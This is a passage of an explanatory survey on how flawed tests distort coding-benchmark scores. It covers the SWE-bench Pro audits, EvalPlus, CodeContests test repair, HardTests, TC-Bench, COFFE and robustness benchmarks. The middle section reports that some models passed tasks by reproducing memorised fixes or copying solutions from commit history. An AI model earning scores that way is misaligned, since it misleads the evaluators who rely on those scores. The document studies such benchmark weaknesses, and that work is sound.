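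The LessWrong post that described the flipt task appeared the day after OpenAI's recommendation and advised against switching. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks with help from Claude, and argues that the lists of requirements often go far beyond what the tests check. Naming every function in a list keeps correct patches from failing narrow tests, but it also shows the model how to write the solution.

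In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its repository, running tests and reading past attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five experienced engineers examined each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

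Some of these tasks have low-coverage tests, which accept incomplete patches instead of rejecting correct programs. This was the main problem for about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in the agents' review and about 69 (9.4%) in the engineers' review. Excluding them reduces the totals from 200 and 249 to about 170 (23%) and 180 (25%). The two reviews therefore nearly agreed on how many tasks were unfair to the model, and most of the difference between the original totals comes from weak tests. The remaining tasks have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions.

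The 30% is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. It could still be too low, because the reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

In October 2026, Scale Labs' page on the benchmark still described the original safeguards and did not mention the audit. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported auditing the full set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter had raised this in the benchmark's repository and received no reply. Aggarwal and Hu describe a repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revised 102 of the 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

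### From flawed tasks to rejected patches

The number of flawed tasks doesn't show how many correct patches failed, because a narrow test may reject nearly every correct patch or only an unusual one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same distinction about the 53 Verified tasks for which SWE-ABS at first added tests tied to the human fix.

Aggarwal and Hu estimated both quantities. They first asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether a competent developer could write a reasonable, correct patch that the tests would reject. They gave the models only the task description and the tests, and counted a task as overspecified if both models answered yes. On tasks whose quality was already known, this method found 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

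The method flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). Its error rates may be higher on ordinary tasks than on the known tasks, which were clear cases. For Pro, Aggarwal and Hu had no set of tasks known to be fair, so they could not measure how often the method flagged fair tasks.

The top 30 agents on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the unflagged ones. Unfair tests could explain this gap, but the flagged tasks might also be harder. The researchers therefore had Claude rewrite the flagged tests to accept other reasonable patches. The new tests still had to fail on the original code and pass with the human fix and with patches that had passed the original tests. Of the 2,186 patches for these tasks that had failed the original tests, 1,331 (61%) passed the looser ones.

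Loosening any test can let more patches through, so the researchers also required Claude to loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that the researchers read had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. When Claude was given the same instructions for both groups and allowed to refuse, it loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks and none of the 79 others. This is not independent evidence, because Claude was also one of the two judges.

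If all 1,331 patches were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu present this as an upper limit, since a looser test can accept wrong patches. One of their rewritten tests accepts any absolute path that ends in pylint, including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`. Even so, the possible gain is large enough to matter beside the 16.6 points that the leading agent lost under SWE-ABS's stricter tests. Both corrections depend on disputed judgements about what the issue requires.

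Datacurve, which sells a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-bench Pro's tests give the wrong result. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company took 30 random tasks, collected attempts from ten model configurations, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in this result, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

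The figures still show how the balance of errors changes as models improve. If a share $p$ of a model's patches is correct, the tests reject a share $r$ of the correct ones and accept a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the measured score is

$$p(1-r)+(1-p)f.$$

With Datacurve's rates, a model with 20% correct patches would score 22%, slightly too high, while one with 80% would score 62.5%, far too low. The errors cancel when about 26% of the patches are correct. Scores go from too high to too low because a stronger model produces fewer wrong patches that the tests might accept and more correct ones that they might reject.

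If the tests rejected 24% of every model's correct programs, a model that solved every task would score only 76%. But by July 2026, the best score on the public Pro tasks was 80.3%. The 24% estimate may be too high because it came from a small sample, or the strongest models may be better at producing the details that the hidden tests require.

### How memorised details help

A model trained on a project's code or release notes may reproduce a name or value that the task description omits. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and it included the parameter in its solution. An equally skilled programmer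 who did not know the later version of Django would probably have failed the tests.

To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every Verified task, with up to 15 turns for each. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the human fix and the tests, and used a separate model to check that GPT-5's prompts did not reveal too much. GPT-5.2-Chat needed only a short hint to name the method that the developers had changed and the condition they had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new search pattern from a fix when given only the task's identifier.

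Later scores also show that a model can pass most of the flawed tasks. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 95.0%, which leaves about 25 failures, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have memorized some of the missing details, but the score alone doesn't show how many.

A model can also guess a detail or infer it from the surrounding code. Four of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu classed as fair turned out to require an arbitrary choice, such as the exact wording of an error message. Nearly all the leading agents made the expected choice anyway. The researchers suggest asking models for the missing details with and without access to the repository. If a model can supply a detail from the issue alone, memory is a more likely explanation than inference from the code.

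The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the project's commit history. A copied fix uses the names that narrow tests expect, so it passes tests that a correct, independently written patch would fail.

SWE-bench Pro was designed to limit memorisation by using public code with licences that discourage companies from training on it. In February 2026, OpenAI found far fewer signs of memorisation there than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it acknowledged in a note beside the model's Pro score that labs had found evidence of memorisation.

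Narrow tests favour models exposed to the project's later code, though this doesn't necessarily change which model comes first. On SWE-Milestone, Ding found that removing the affected tests left the ranking mostly unchanged. It did change scores within individual repositories, where the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the names the developers had chosen.

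## How test suites are strengthened and judged

Benchmark designers can strengthen a weak test suite by adding tests, but each new test needs an input that the task allows and the right expected output. If either is wrong, the test may reject correct programs. Most methods therefore generate many inputs, discard the invalid ones and run trusted solutions to get the expected outputs.

### EvalPlus as an algorithm

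In 2023, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to add tests to HumanEval. It has four steps.

1. **Contracts.** A contract is a condition that every valid input must satisfy, written as a line of code such as `assert n > 0`. The team wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks.
2. **Seed inputs.** ChatGPT receives the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to write difficult ones. Three different prompts produce about 30 seed inputs per task, and EvalPlus discards any that the task does not allow.
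3. **Mutation.** EvalPlus picks an input at random from the pool, changes it slightly and adds the result to the pool if it satisfies the contract. It repeats this for up to an hour per task, aiming for 1,000 new inputs.
4. **Comparison.** EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input. If their outputs differ, the program fails.

EvalPlus mutates each input according to its data type. It raises or lowers a number by one, and it removes, repeats or changes part of a text. In a list, it can remove, repeat or add an item, and it applies the same rules to the items inside, so [6,8,1] might become [6,8,2] or [6,8,1,1]. EvalPlus also reuses fragments of earlier inputs, which makes mutated inputs more likely to keep the structure the task requires.

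ChatGPT and mutation complement each other in generating test inputs. ChatGPT could write inputs with a required structure, such as a palindrome, which mutation's random changes rarely produce. But it was too slow and expensive to write a thousand inputs for every task, whereas mutation is cheap.

The contracts keep correct programs from being failed on inputs the task doesn't cover. If a task defines a function only for positive numbers, two correct programs may behave differently on −3, and a test with that input would wrongly fail one of them. The comparison also needs a correct reference, so the team first rewrote HumanEval's reference solutions.

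### What the extra tests changed

The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per task, compared with 9.6 in the original by the team's count. Four of the original tasks compare the program with the reference on about 100 random inputs, and without those four tasks the original average is 7.3. Liu and colleagues graded 26 models on both versions. The table shows four of them, each graded on one program per task.

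| Model (2023) | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4 solved 145 tasks on the original tests but only 125 on the new ones. WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT on the original tests and finished two tasks ahead on the new ones. Phind-CodeLlama went from three tasks behind ChatGPT to six ahead. Liu and colleagues say that the new tests corrected the ranking.

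The paper's results from repeated sampling make the changes in rank less certain. With many programs per task, ChatGPT still beat WizardCoder-CodeLlama on HumanEval+, by 62.5% to 54.5%, and Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests. The drop in scores is well supported, since almost every model scored lower on HumanEval+, but the changes in rank depend partly on how the models generated their programs.

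The losses also grew with the number of attempts. The largest relative fall was 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100, which is expected if more attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass a weak suite. These models are now long out of date, but later methods still follow the same basic plan.

### AlphaCode's repair of CodeContests

In 2022, Li and colleagues added tests to CodeContests by mutating existing inputs. They randomly raised or lowered integers, swapped or changed characters, and flipped bits in binary inputs. They then ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected output. They stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem, and 6.3% of problems did not reach 200.

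They also dropped problems from the validation and test sets if they had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or if every test had the same expected output. This prevents a program that always prints NO from solving a problem.

Together, the new tests and the dropped problems cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. After these changes, another 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow for the contest's limits. A small change to a short input usually gives another short input, on which a slow program finishes in time.

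Agreement between 30 programs was also a poor check on whether an input was valid. *CodeContests+* checked 1.18 million of the generated tests against the rules in the problem statements, and only 67.1% satisfied them. For example, a problem may specify that its input is a graph with no cycles. One random change can add a cycle, yet thirty programs that use the same standard algorithm may still all print the same meaningless answer.

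The same paper reports that on more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct human programs. It attributes this to invalid inputs and missing checkers.

This is hard to reconcile with the later *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that the original tests accept 85.2% of correct programs on average. If the tests for 39% of problems rejected at least nine tenths of the correct programs, and each problem counted equally, the average would be at most about 65%. Cai and colleagues first removed programs that did not run or that failed the public examples, which may explain part of the difference.

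### Programs that generate the inputs

*CodeContests+* has a language model write a short program that generates test inputs, because the model cannot directly print very large ones, such as a graph with a million points. The model reads the problem statement, lists the rules for valid inputs, identifies likely mistakes and writes the generator. It also writes about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings, from small inputs to very large ones.

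A second model writes a validator, which checks each input against the problem's rules. If an input breaks a rule, the validator reports which one, and the first model revises its generator. To catch validators that are too strict, the researchers require them to accept the sample inputs in the problem statement, but they had no automatic way to catch a validator that overlooks a rule. *AutoCode* (2025) uses the same design and explains that the validator mainly prevents correct programs from being rejected, while varied inputs prevent incorrect programs from being accepted.

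*CodeContests+* then judged both sets of tests on 1.72 million human submissions already labelled right or wrong. Its smallest version has about 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as the original. Even so, its tests met the paper's standard for accepting correct programs and rejecting wrong ones on over 80% more problems than the original tests did.

Some mistakes show up only on inputs of a particular shape. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must add up the distances from every point in a tree to the root. A naive program walks the whole path from each point. On a random tree with 100,000 points, the paths are short and the program needs on the order of a million steps. If the tree is a single chain, it needs about 5 billion. A large random test would therefore accept a program that is too slow on a chain of the same size.

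He and colleagues had GPT-4o produce inputs in four ways:

- It wrote ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement.
- It wrote a generator for random inputs within the permitted ranges.
- If the answers fell into categories such as YES and NO, it instead wrote a separate generator for each category.
- It described several flawed solutions, worked out where each would fail, and wrote generators for those cases.

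To produce the expected outputs, up to eight human solutions were run to find two that agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. Only the inputs on which those two agreed were kept. The whole process cost about $0.23 per problem.

They tested the result on programs whose correctness they knew from official contest tests or judges. The table shows programs that GPT-4o wrote for the hardest group of problems. TACO is an older dataset in which a language model wrote the test inputs directly.

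| Tests | Accepted programs that were correct | Correct programs that were accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 63.3% | 74.8% |
| CodeContests | 57.7% | 91.6% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 47.3% | 99.8% |
| HardTests, with random and category inputs added | 76.6% | 97.8% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 82.4% | 96.4% |

Nearly every correct program passed the tests with directly written inputs, but more than half of the programs that passed were wrong. The generators eliminated most of these false passes but also led to the rejection of about three in every hundred correct programs.

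The figures in the middle column also depend on where the programs came from. When a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, generated them, only 55.9% of the programs that the full HardTests suite accepted were correct, because far more of the submitted programs were wrong. On programs written by people, averaged over all difficulty levels, TACO did slightly better than HardTests on this measure (81.5% versus 79.1%), but it also rejected many more correct programs.

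### Coverage, planted bugs and known wrong programs

Because the number of tests says little about how good a suite is, researchers use other measures, and three of them appear in EvalPlus.

Branch coverage is the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests trigger. Suppose a function returns "adult" if `age >= 18` and "child" otherwise. Tests with ages 10 and 30 trigger both outcomes, so branch coverage is 100%.

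Mutation testing plants small bugs in a correct program and counts how many the tests detect. For example, a planted bug might replace `>=` with `>`. The tests for ages 10 and 30 miss it, and only a test for age 18 detects it. These mutations change the program, whereas those in EvalPlus and AlphaCode change the inputs.

The third measure is how many programs known to be wrong the suite rejects. These programs, such as failed contest submissions or faulty programs from other models, contain mistakes that people or models really made, which may be very different from a changed comparison sign.

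Liu and colleagues compared the three measures by shrinking HumanEval+. For each measure, they kept the original tests and added as few new ones as they could while matching the full suite on that measure. The coverage version, for example, runs every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs. For the version based on wrong programs, they used only wrong programs from models other than the one being graded, so that the tests could not be tailored to that model's own errors.

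| What the chosen tests preserve | Tests per task | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's 20 newly rejected programs that they catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original HumanEval) | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Detection of planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Rejection of other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Everything (full HumanEval+) | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

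The last column gives the scores as numbers of tasks. The coverage version and the full suite have the same branch coverage of the reference solution, but the coverage version accepts 16 of the 20 programs that the full suite rejects. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that a suite will catch wrong programs. Low coverage is more informative, because a test can't find a bug in code it never runs.

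High coverage does not guarantee that tests will catch wrong programs, partly because researchers usually measure coverage on the reference solution, while the bug is in a different program. One faulty answer to HumanEval problem 58 fails only on certain numbers, and no branch of the reference corresponds to that mistake. The tests in *VeriContest* (2026) run 99.60% of the lines in its reference programs, but that figure alone does not measure how many wrong programs the tests would reject.

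The advantage of planted bugs over coverage was clear only for the strongest models. StarCoder got the same score on both versions, and for the smallest CodeGen model the coverage version caught one more wrong program. Using other models' mistakes worked better than either for every model except the weakest, StableLM, which got the same score on all three versions. That method also added more tests. But it needs a supply of wrong programs, and a new model may make mistakes that no earlier model made.

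### Which wrong programs to use

Judging a test suite against a large collection of wrong programs can make the suite look better than it is. Many failed contest submissions contain the same few errors, so a suite that catches only those can reject nearly all of the collection. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TC-Bench, a benchmark designed to remove this repetition.

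They record the results for each problem in a matrix with one row per wrong program and one column per official test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. They give this example:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs B and C fail the same tests, so keeping both adds nothing. The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so the results of those two tests determine the third. The matrix has three independent rows and three independent columns, so its rank is 3.

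The number of tests needed to catch all these programs is at most the rank of the matrix. A set of that many independent columns, here tests 1, 2 and 4, is enough. Every other column is a combination of these, so a program with a 0 in all three, meaning it passed them, would have a 0 in every column and pass every test. The matrix contains only programs known to fail, so each one must fail at least one of the three.

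Fewer tests may be enough. In the example, tests 3 and 4 together reject all four programs, although A and B get the same results on both. The limit also applies only to the programs in the matrix. A new wrong program could fail test 3 and pass the other three tests, so deleting test 3 from a real benchmark would be risky.

Luo and colleagues first drop wrong programs that fail more than 80% of the tests, since almost any suite would catch those. They use the rank to decide how many of the remaining programs to keep for each problem, then search for a set of that size whose programs overlap as little as possible in the tests they fail. TC-Bench has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, or about 11 per problem.

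The scores depended heavily on the choice of wrong programs. On a sample of 100 problems, tests generated by one method with Claude 4 rejected nearly all of the wrong programs in the full collection, but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. Across the whole benchmark, Claude 4 with the HardTests method did best, rejecting 63.0%. These models date from 2025, so the figure is a baseline for newer ones.

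TC-Bench measures how many kinds of error a suite can detect. It deliberately over-represents rare mistakes, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that 37% of a model's wrong programs would pass. Testing a suite on the full collection shows how it performs on the errors that contestants typically make.

### Correct programs lost when tests are added

Under strict scoring, a program must pass every test, so each extra test could wrongly fail a correct program. Cai and colleagues used about 11 million human submissions to measure how often tests fail correct programs and how often they pass incorrect ones. The three versions of CodeContests+ differ only in how many times each test generator was run.

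| Tests | Average number per problem | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 95.81 | 85.18% | 81.52% |
| CodeContests+, one run | 25.36 | 85.68% | 86.03% |
| CodeContests+, three runs | 61.62 | 85.05% | 88.82% |
| CodeContests+, five runs | 97.19 | 83.84% | 89.35% |
| CodeContests-O | 40.19 | 89.37% | 90.89% |

Going from one run to five rejects another 3.32% of the wrong programs but also another 1.84% of the correct ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on the model being graded. If a share $p$ of its programs is correct, the extra tests do more harm than good when

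$$1.84\,p > 3.32\,(1-p),$$

which happens once $p$ is above about 64%. The rates come from human programs and may differ for a model's, but strong models now exceed that share on many benchmarks. A suite that improves the grading of weak models may make the grading of strong ones worse.

Cai and colleagues built the CodeContests-O dataset so that its tests would reject fewer correct programs and also accept fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 writes a generator and a checker, and the system runs the resulting tests on programs known to be right or wrong. The system then shows GPT-5 which programs the tests misjudged, and GPT-5 revises its work, for up to three rounds. The first tests accepted 86.04% of correct programs and rejected 89.42% of wrong ones, and the revisions raised these rates to 89.37% and 90.89%.

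These are the best results in the comparison. The gain from the revisions may be smaller on new programs, because Cai and colleagues used the same pool of programs to guide the revisions and to measure the result. The first draft did not have this advantage, and it was already slightly better than five runs of CodeContests+ on both measures.

Cai and colleagues also found that HardTests accepts only 68.06% of correct programs, whereas He and colleagues had reported average rates above 90%. Cai and colleagues suggest that HardTests focuses too much on edge cases. But a valid edge case should not fail a correct program, so invalid inputs, faulty output checks or time limits seem more likely causes. The two papers also used different problems and programs.

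A new test may also reject a supposedly correct program because the program was actually wrong. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* when they added tests to CodeContests. They had a model write ten input generators per problem and ran each generator 15 times. They kept a batch of 15 inputs only if at least two trusted human solutions gave identical outputs on all of them.

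On 257 problems, the new tests cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the share of supposedly correct programs that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. The second drop varied widely, from zero on 121 problems to more than 50 percentage points on 20.

The researchers examined some of the cases by hand:

| Problem | Wrong programs that passed, before and after | "Correct" programs that passed, before and after | What they found |
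|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% | The three newly rejected programs had real bugs |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.67% | The newly rejected programs had real bugs |
| 67 | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% | The inputs were so large that correct programs ran out of time |
| 97 | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% | An input broke the problem's rules |

Problems 103 and 97 look equally successful when judged only on the wrong programs. The results for correct programs show the difference, but they do not settle every case. If a moderate share of correct programs fail, the tests may have exposed a common bug or may contain a few invalid inputs.

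For correctness tests, Chambon and colleagues used fixed limits to decide which tests and problems to keep. They first marked a new test for removal if more than 20% of the trusted programs ran out of time on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong answer. They capped the number of tests removed so that filtering could not undo the repair of the test suite. They then dropped a problem if more than 25% of its trusted programs still failed, or if more than 5% of its wrong programs still passed.

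These limits are a compromise. The problems whose tests reject some trusted programs include many of the hardest, and dropping all of them would leave mostly problems whose original tests were already good enough. Under these limits, the researchers kept Problem 77, whose new tests rejected 19.48% of the trusted programs but cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%.

The choice of trusted programs can affect which tests a designer keeps. Luo and colleagues found that slow but correct programs time out on large, valid inputs, so requiring every trusted program to pass throws away good tests. They therefore used eight correct programs per problem, chosen at random from the fastest group.

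### Tests written by current models

The contest methods get the expected outputs from human solutions, just as UTBoost relies on the human fix for a repository task. Without such a reference, a model has to work out the right answer itself, which is much harder. On TC-Bench, when Claude 4 wrote both inputs and outputs, only 33% of its tests were valid, and they caught 24% of the wrong programs.

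Newer models are better at writing ordinary unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) had four models write tests for 895 functions using four methods, which gave 14,320 results. Of these, 72.1% were good enough for further analysis. The failure rate was 13.4% for GPT-5.4, 15.3% for Gemini-3.6-flash and 17.5% for Gemma-4-31B. Qwen3-Coder-30B's rate was 65.3%, and it produced more than half of all the failures.

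Wrong expected outputs accounted for 15.6% of the failures, or about 4% of all results. Coverage tools can't detect this fault, because a test with the wrong expected output runs the same code as one with the right output.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that larger test suites did not necessarily detect more faults. Model-written suites averaged about 14 to 56 test functions, depending on the model configuration, compared with 23 for human-written suites. The executable share was 82% for human-written suites and between 7% and 78% for model-written ones.

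A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs, so a model can write one without stating an exact output. For a sorting function, the rule might be that no item is smaller than the one before it. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), two systems used Claude Opus 5 to write such tests for existing software. The researchers checked a random sample of 30 distinct failures from each system and found that the software was at fault in 9 cases for one system and 4 for the other. The rest were false alarms, some from tests that required behaviour the documentation did not specify.

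The researchers estimate that the two systems found about 190 and 170 real faults, so the tests are useful to a developer willing to investigate each failure. They are much less suitable for automatic grading, where nobody checks the failures and each false alarm can count against a correct program.

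## Speed, robustness and security

Better tests catch more wrong outputs, but a program can return the right output on every ordinary test and still be unfit for use. It may take hours on a large input, crash on a malformed one or let an attacker read private data. Researchers need different tests to measure speed, robustness and security. (They usually leave it to human reviewers to judge whether the code is clear enough to maintain.)

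### Speed

The simplest way to test speed is to set a time limit, so that a slow program fails as a wrong one does. This works only if some of the inputs are large. Suppose a program must check whether a list contains duplicates. If it compares every pair of items, it makes 45 comparisons for a list of ten items and about 500 billion for a list of a million. If it sorts the list first, a million items take roughly 20 million steps. Both versions finish a ten-item test instantly, so the time limit can tell them apart only on a long list.

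Many slow programs passed the repaired CodeContests tests because the tests included too few large inputs. Li and colleagues checked problems that appeared to be solved and found wrong or slow solutions for 46% of them, but wrong solutions for only 4%.

When a test suite includes large inputs, the time limit can lower a score considerably. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 3.23% of the APPS competition problems. The figure rose to 5.85% when Chen and colleagues also counted problems on which a program ran out of time on some tests but gave no wrong answer. Some of those programs might have printed a wrong answer if allowed to finish, so 5.85% is an upper limit on what Codex would have solved without a time limit.

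A time limit also hides differences between programs that all finish in time. *COFFE* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures speed directly. It has 398 problems that require a single function, from HumanEval and the similar collection MBPP, and 358 that require a whole program, from APPS and CodeContests. For each problem, the team added stress tests with inputs large enough to expose slow code.

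A language model first writes contracts, like those in EvalPlus, that define valid inputs. It then writes code that generates the large inputs, as in CodeContests+, and the system rejects any stress test that breaks a contract. A contract may itself be wrong, so if one rejects more than five tests, a model judges whether the contract or the tests are wrong. The team generated 20 stress tests per problem this way and kept the five that made the reference solution do the most work.

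Running time is an awkward measure because it depends on the machine and on what else the machine is doing. Peng and colleagues start from a standard formula:

$$\text{CPU time}=\text{instructions}\times\text{clock cycles per instruction}\times\text{time per cycle}.$$

One way to compare the speed of programs is to count the instructions that the processor executes and treat the other two factors in running time as properties of the machine. Over ten runs of the same program, running time typically varied by 2.4% to 5.7%, depending on the benchmark, and the instruction count by no more than 0.005%.

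The two measures had a correlation of 0.96 or higher, but the team checked this only on the original inputs, which were mostly small. On large inputs, a program may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory, which raises the number of cycles per instruction without changing the instruction count. *PerfArena* (2026), a newer ranking of models by the performance of their code, adds that instruction counts also do not measure energy use or peak memory.

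COFFE's main score, efficient@k, uses the pass@k formula but counts a program only if it is correct and executes fewer instructions than the best reference solution. On single functions, the highest efficient@1 was 47.0%, from DeepSeek Coder V2, which wrote correct code for 79.9% of the problems. On whole programs, the highest was 46.5%, from Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote correct code for 89.1%. These comparisons are approximate because the published efficiency scores correspond to whole numbers of problems only if the team left out 19 of the function problems and 100 of the whole-program problems.

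This standard is demanding, especially for whole programs, where the model has to beat the fastest of about 67 human solutions. It is also all-or-nothing, so a program that is 1% slower than the reference scores zero, as does one that is 100 times slower. An average speedup gives partial credit, but a few very large improvements can raise it even when many programs are slow. GPT-4o's correct functions were on average 8.3 times as fast as the reference, yet about 40% of them were slower than it.

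The models in COFFE date from 2024 or earlier, but later work also finds that correct code is often slow. *PerfArena* reports that equally correct models differ in how efficient their code is. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes a comparison in six programming languages in which models consistently wrote slower code than human experts. The gap was larger in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

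Speed tests need correct expected outputs too. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the test cases in EffiBench, a widely used efficiency benchmark. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) found that 122 of EffiBench's 1,000 problems had defective tests, some with wrong expected values and some with no test cases. A benchmark can reduce this risk by making its inputs more demanding in stages. *TRACE* (2026), which measures the speed of code that models translate from one language to another, starts with ten small tests per problem and generates progressively more demanding ones.

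### Robustness to bad input

Robustness can mean that a single program copes with bad input, or that the model writing the programs still solves a task after someone rewords it.

In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind. Their benchmark, RAL-Bench, has 38 tasks based on real Python projects. The model receives a short description and a list of the modules it must provide, then writes the whole application in one pass without running it. Each task has about 11 functional tests and 4 robustness tests. The robustness tests use invalid, extreme or unexpected inputs, and the robustness score is the share of these tests that the application passes.

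| Model | Functional tests passed | Robustness tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29.8% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 39.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.9% | 66.4% |

Among these five models, the two oldest passed the fewest functional tests and the most robustness tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo is unlikely to write more robust software than Gemini 3 Pro. One possible explanation is that some robustness tests only require the program to report an error when the input is invalid. A program that reports an error for every input would pass them, just as a program that always prints NO passes half the tests for some contest problems. Running such a program through the suite would show how many robustness tests it passes.

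Pan and colleagues also planted two bugs in each of the 38 projects. The functional tests caught all 76, which shows that they can detect serious faults. The robustness tests caught 37.5%. But none of the planted bugs could be caught only by a robustness test, so the experiment gives little evidence of what the robustness tests add.

### Robustness to rewording

ReCode, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model still solves a problem after a change in presentation that preserves its meaning. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), which uses ReCode to compare ways of feeding text to a model, lists four kinds of change: to the function's name, the wording of the description, the syntax of the code in the prompt, and the code's formatting. ReCode provides five random variants of each kind for every HumanEval problem, and a model gets credit only if it solves all five. *Feedback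 Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) calls this measure robust pass@k.

Formatting can affect a model even though it should not affect a good programmer. Most language models read text in tokens, chunks of a few characters, and a change in spacing can alter how the text is divided. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model that read tokens lost much of its score when the formatting changed, while a model of the same size that read bytes stayed stable or improved.

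A worst-case score can fall for reasons other than the wording. As with pass^k, a model with an independent 90% chance on each variant will solve all five only 59% of the time. It would do no better on five runs of the original wording, so researchers need to make that comparison before attributing the drop to the rewording. Some variants may also change the task. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) says in its summary of ReCode that human judges confirmed that over 90% of the altered prompts kept their meaning. If 10% did not, and were spread at random, about 41% of problems would have at least one faulty variant among five.

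Newer studies often compare averages instead. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) alters prompts in seven ways, from single characters to whole sentences, and tests models with and without step-by-step reasoning. It measures relative degradation, the fall in the score as a share of the original score. A drop from 80% to 60% is a degradation of 25%. But if rewording makes a model fail ten problems it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its degradation is zero, even though twenty results changed. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) notes that the earlier studies it reviews all relied on aggregate measures, such as the share of altered prompts that made a model fail.

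The wording of task descriptions can affect scores enough to change a ranking. Pan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 three times on each of three versions of the RAL-Bench task descriptions. It passed 41.8% of the functional tests with the original wording, 49.7% with a clarified version and 49.2% with a paraphrase. Pan and colleagues call these differences small, but GPT-5.2 was about two points behind the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, with the original wording, and its score with the paraphrase was five points above Gemini's published score. A two-point lead may therefore depend on how the tasks are phrased. The experiment doesn't show which model is better, because Gemini might also have gained from the paraphrase.

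### Security

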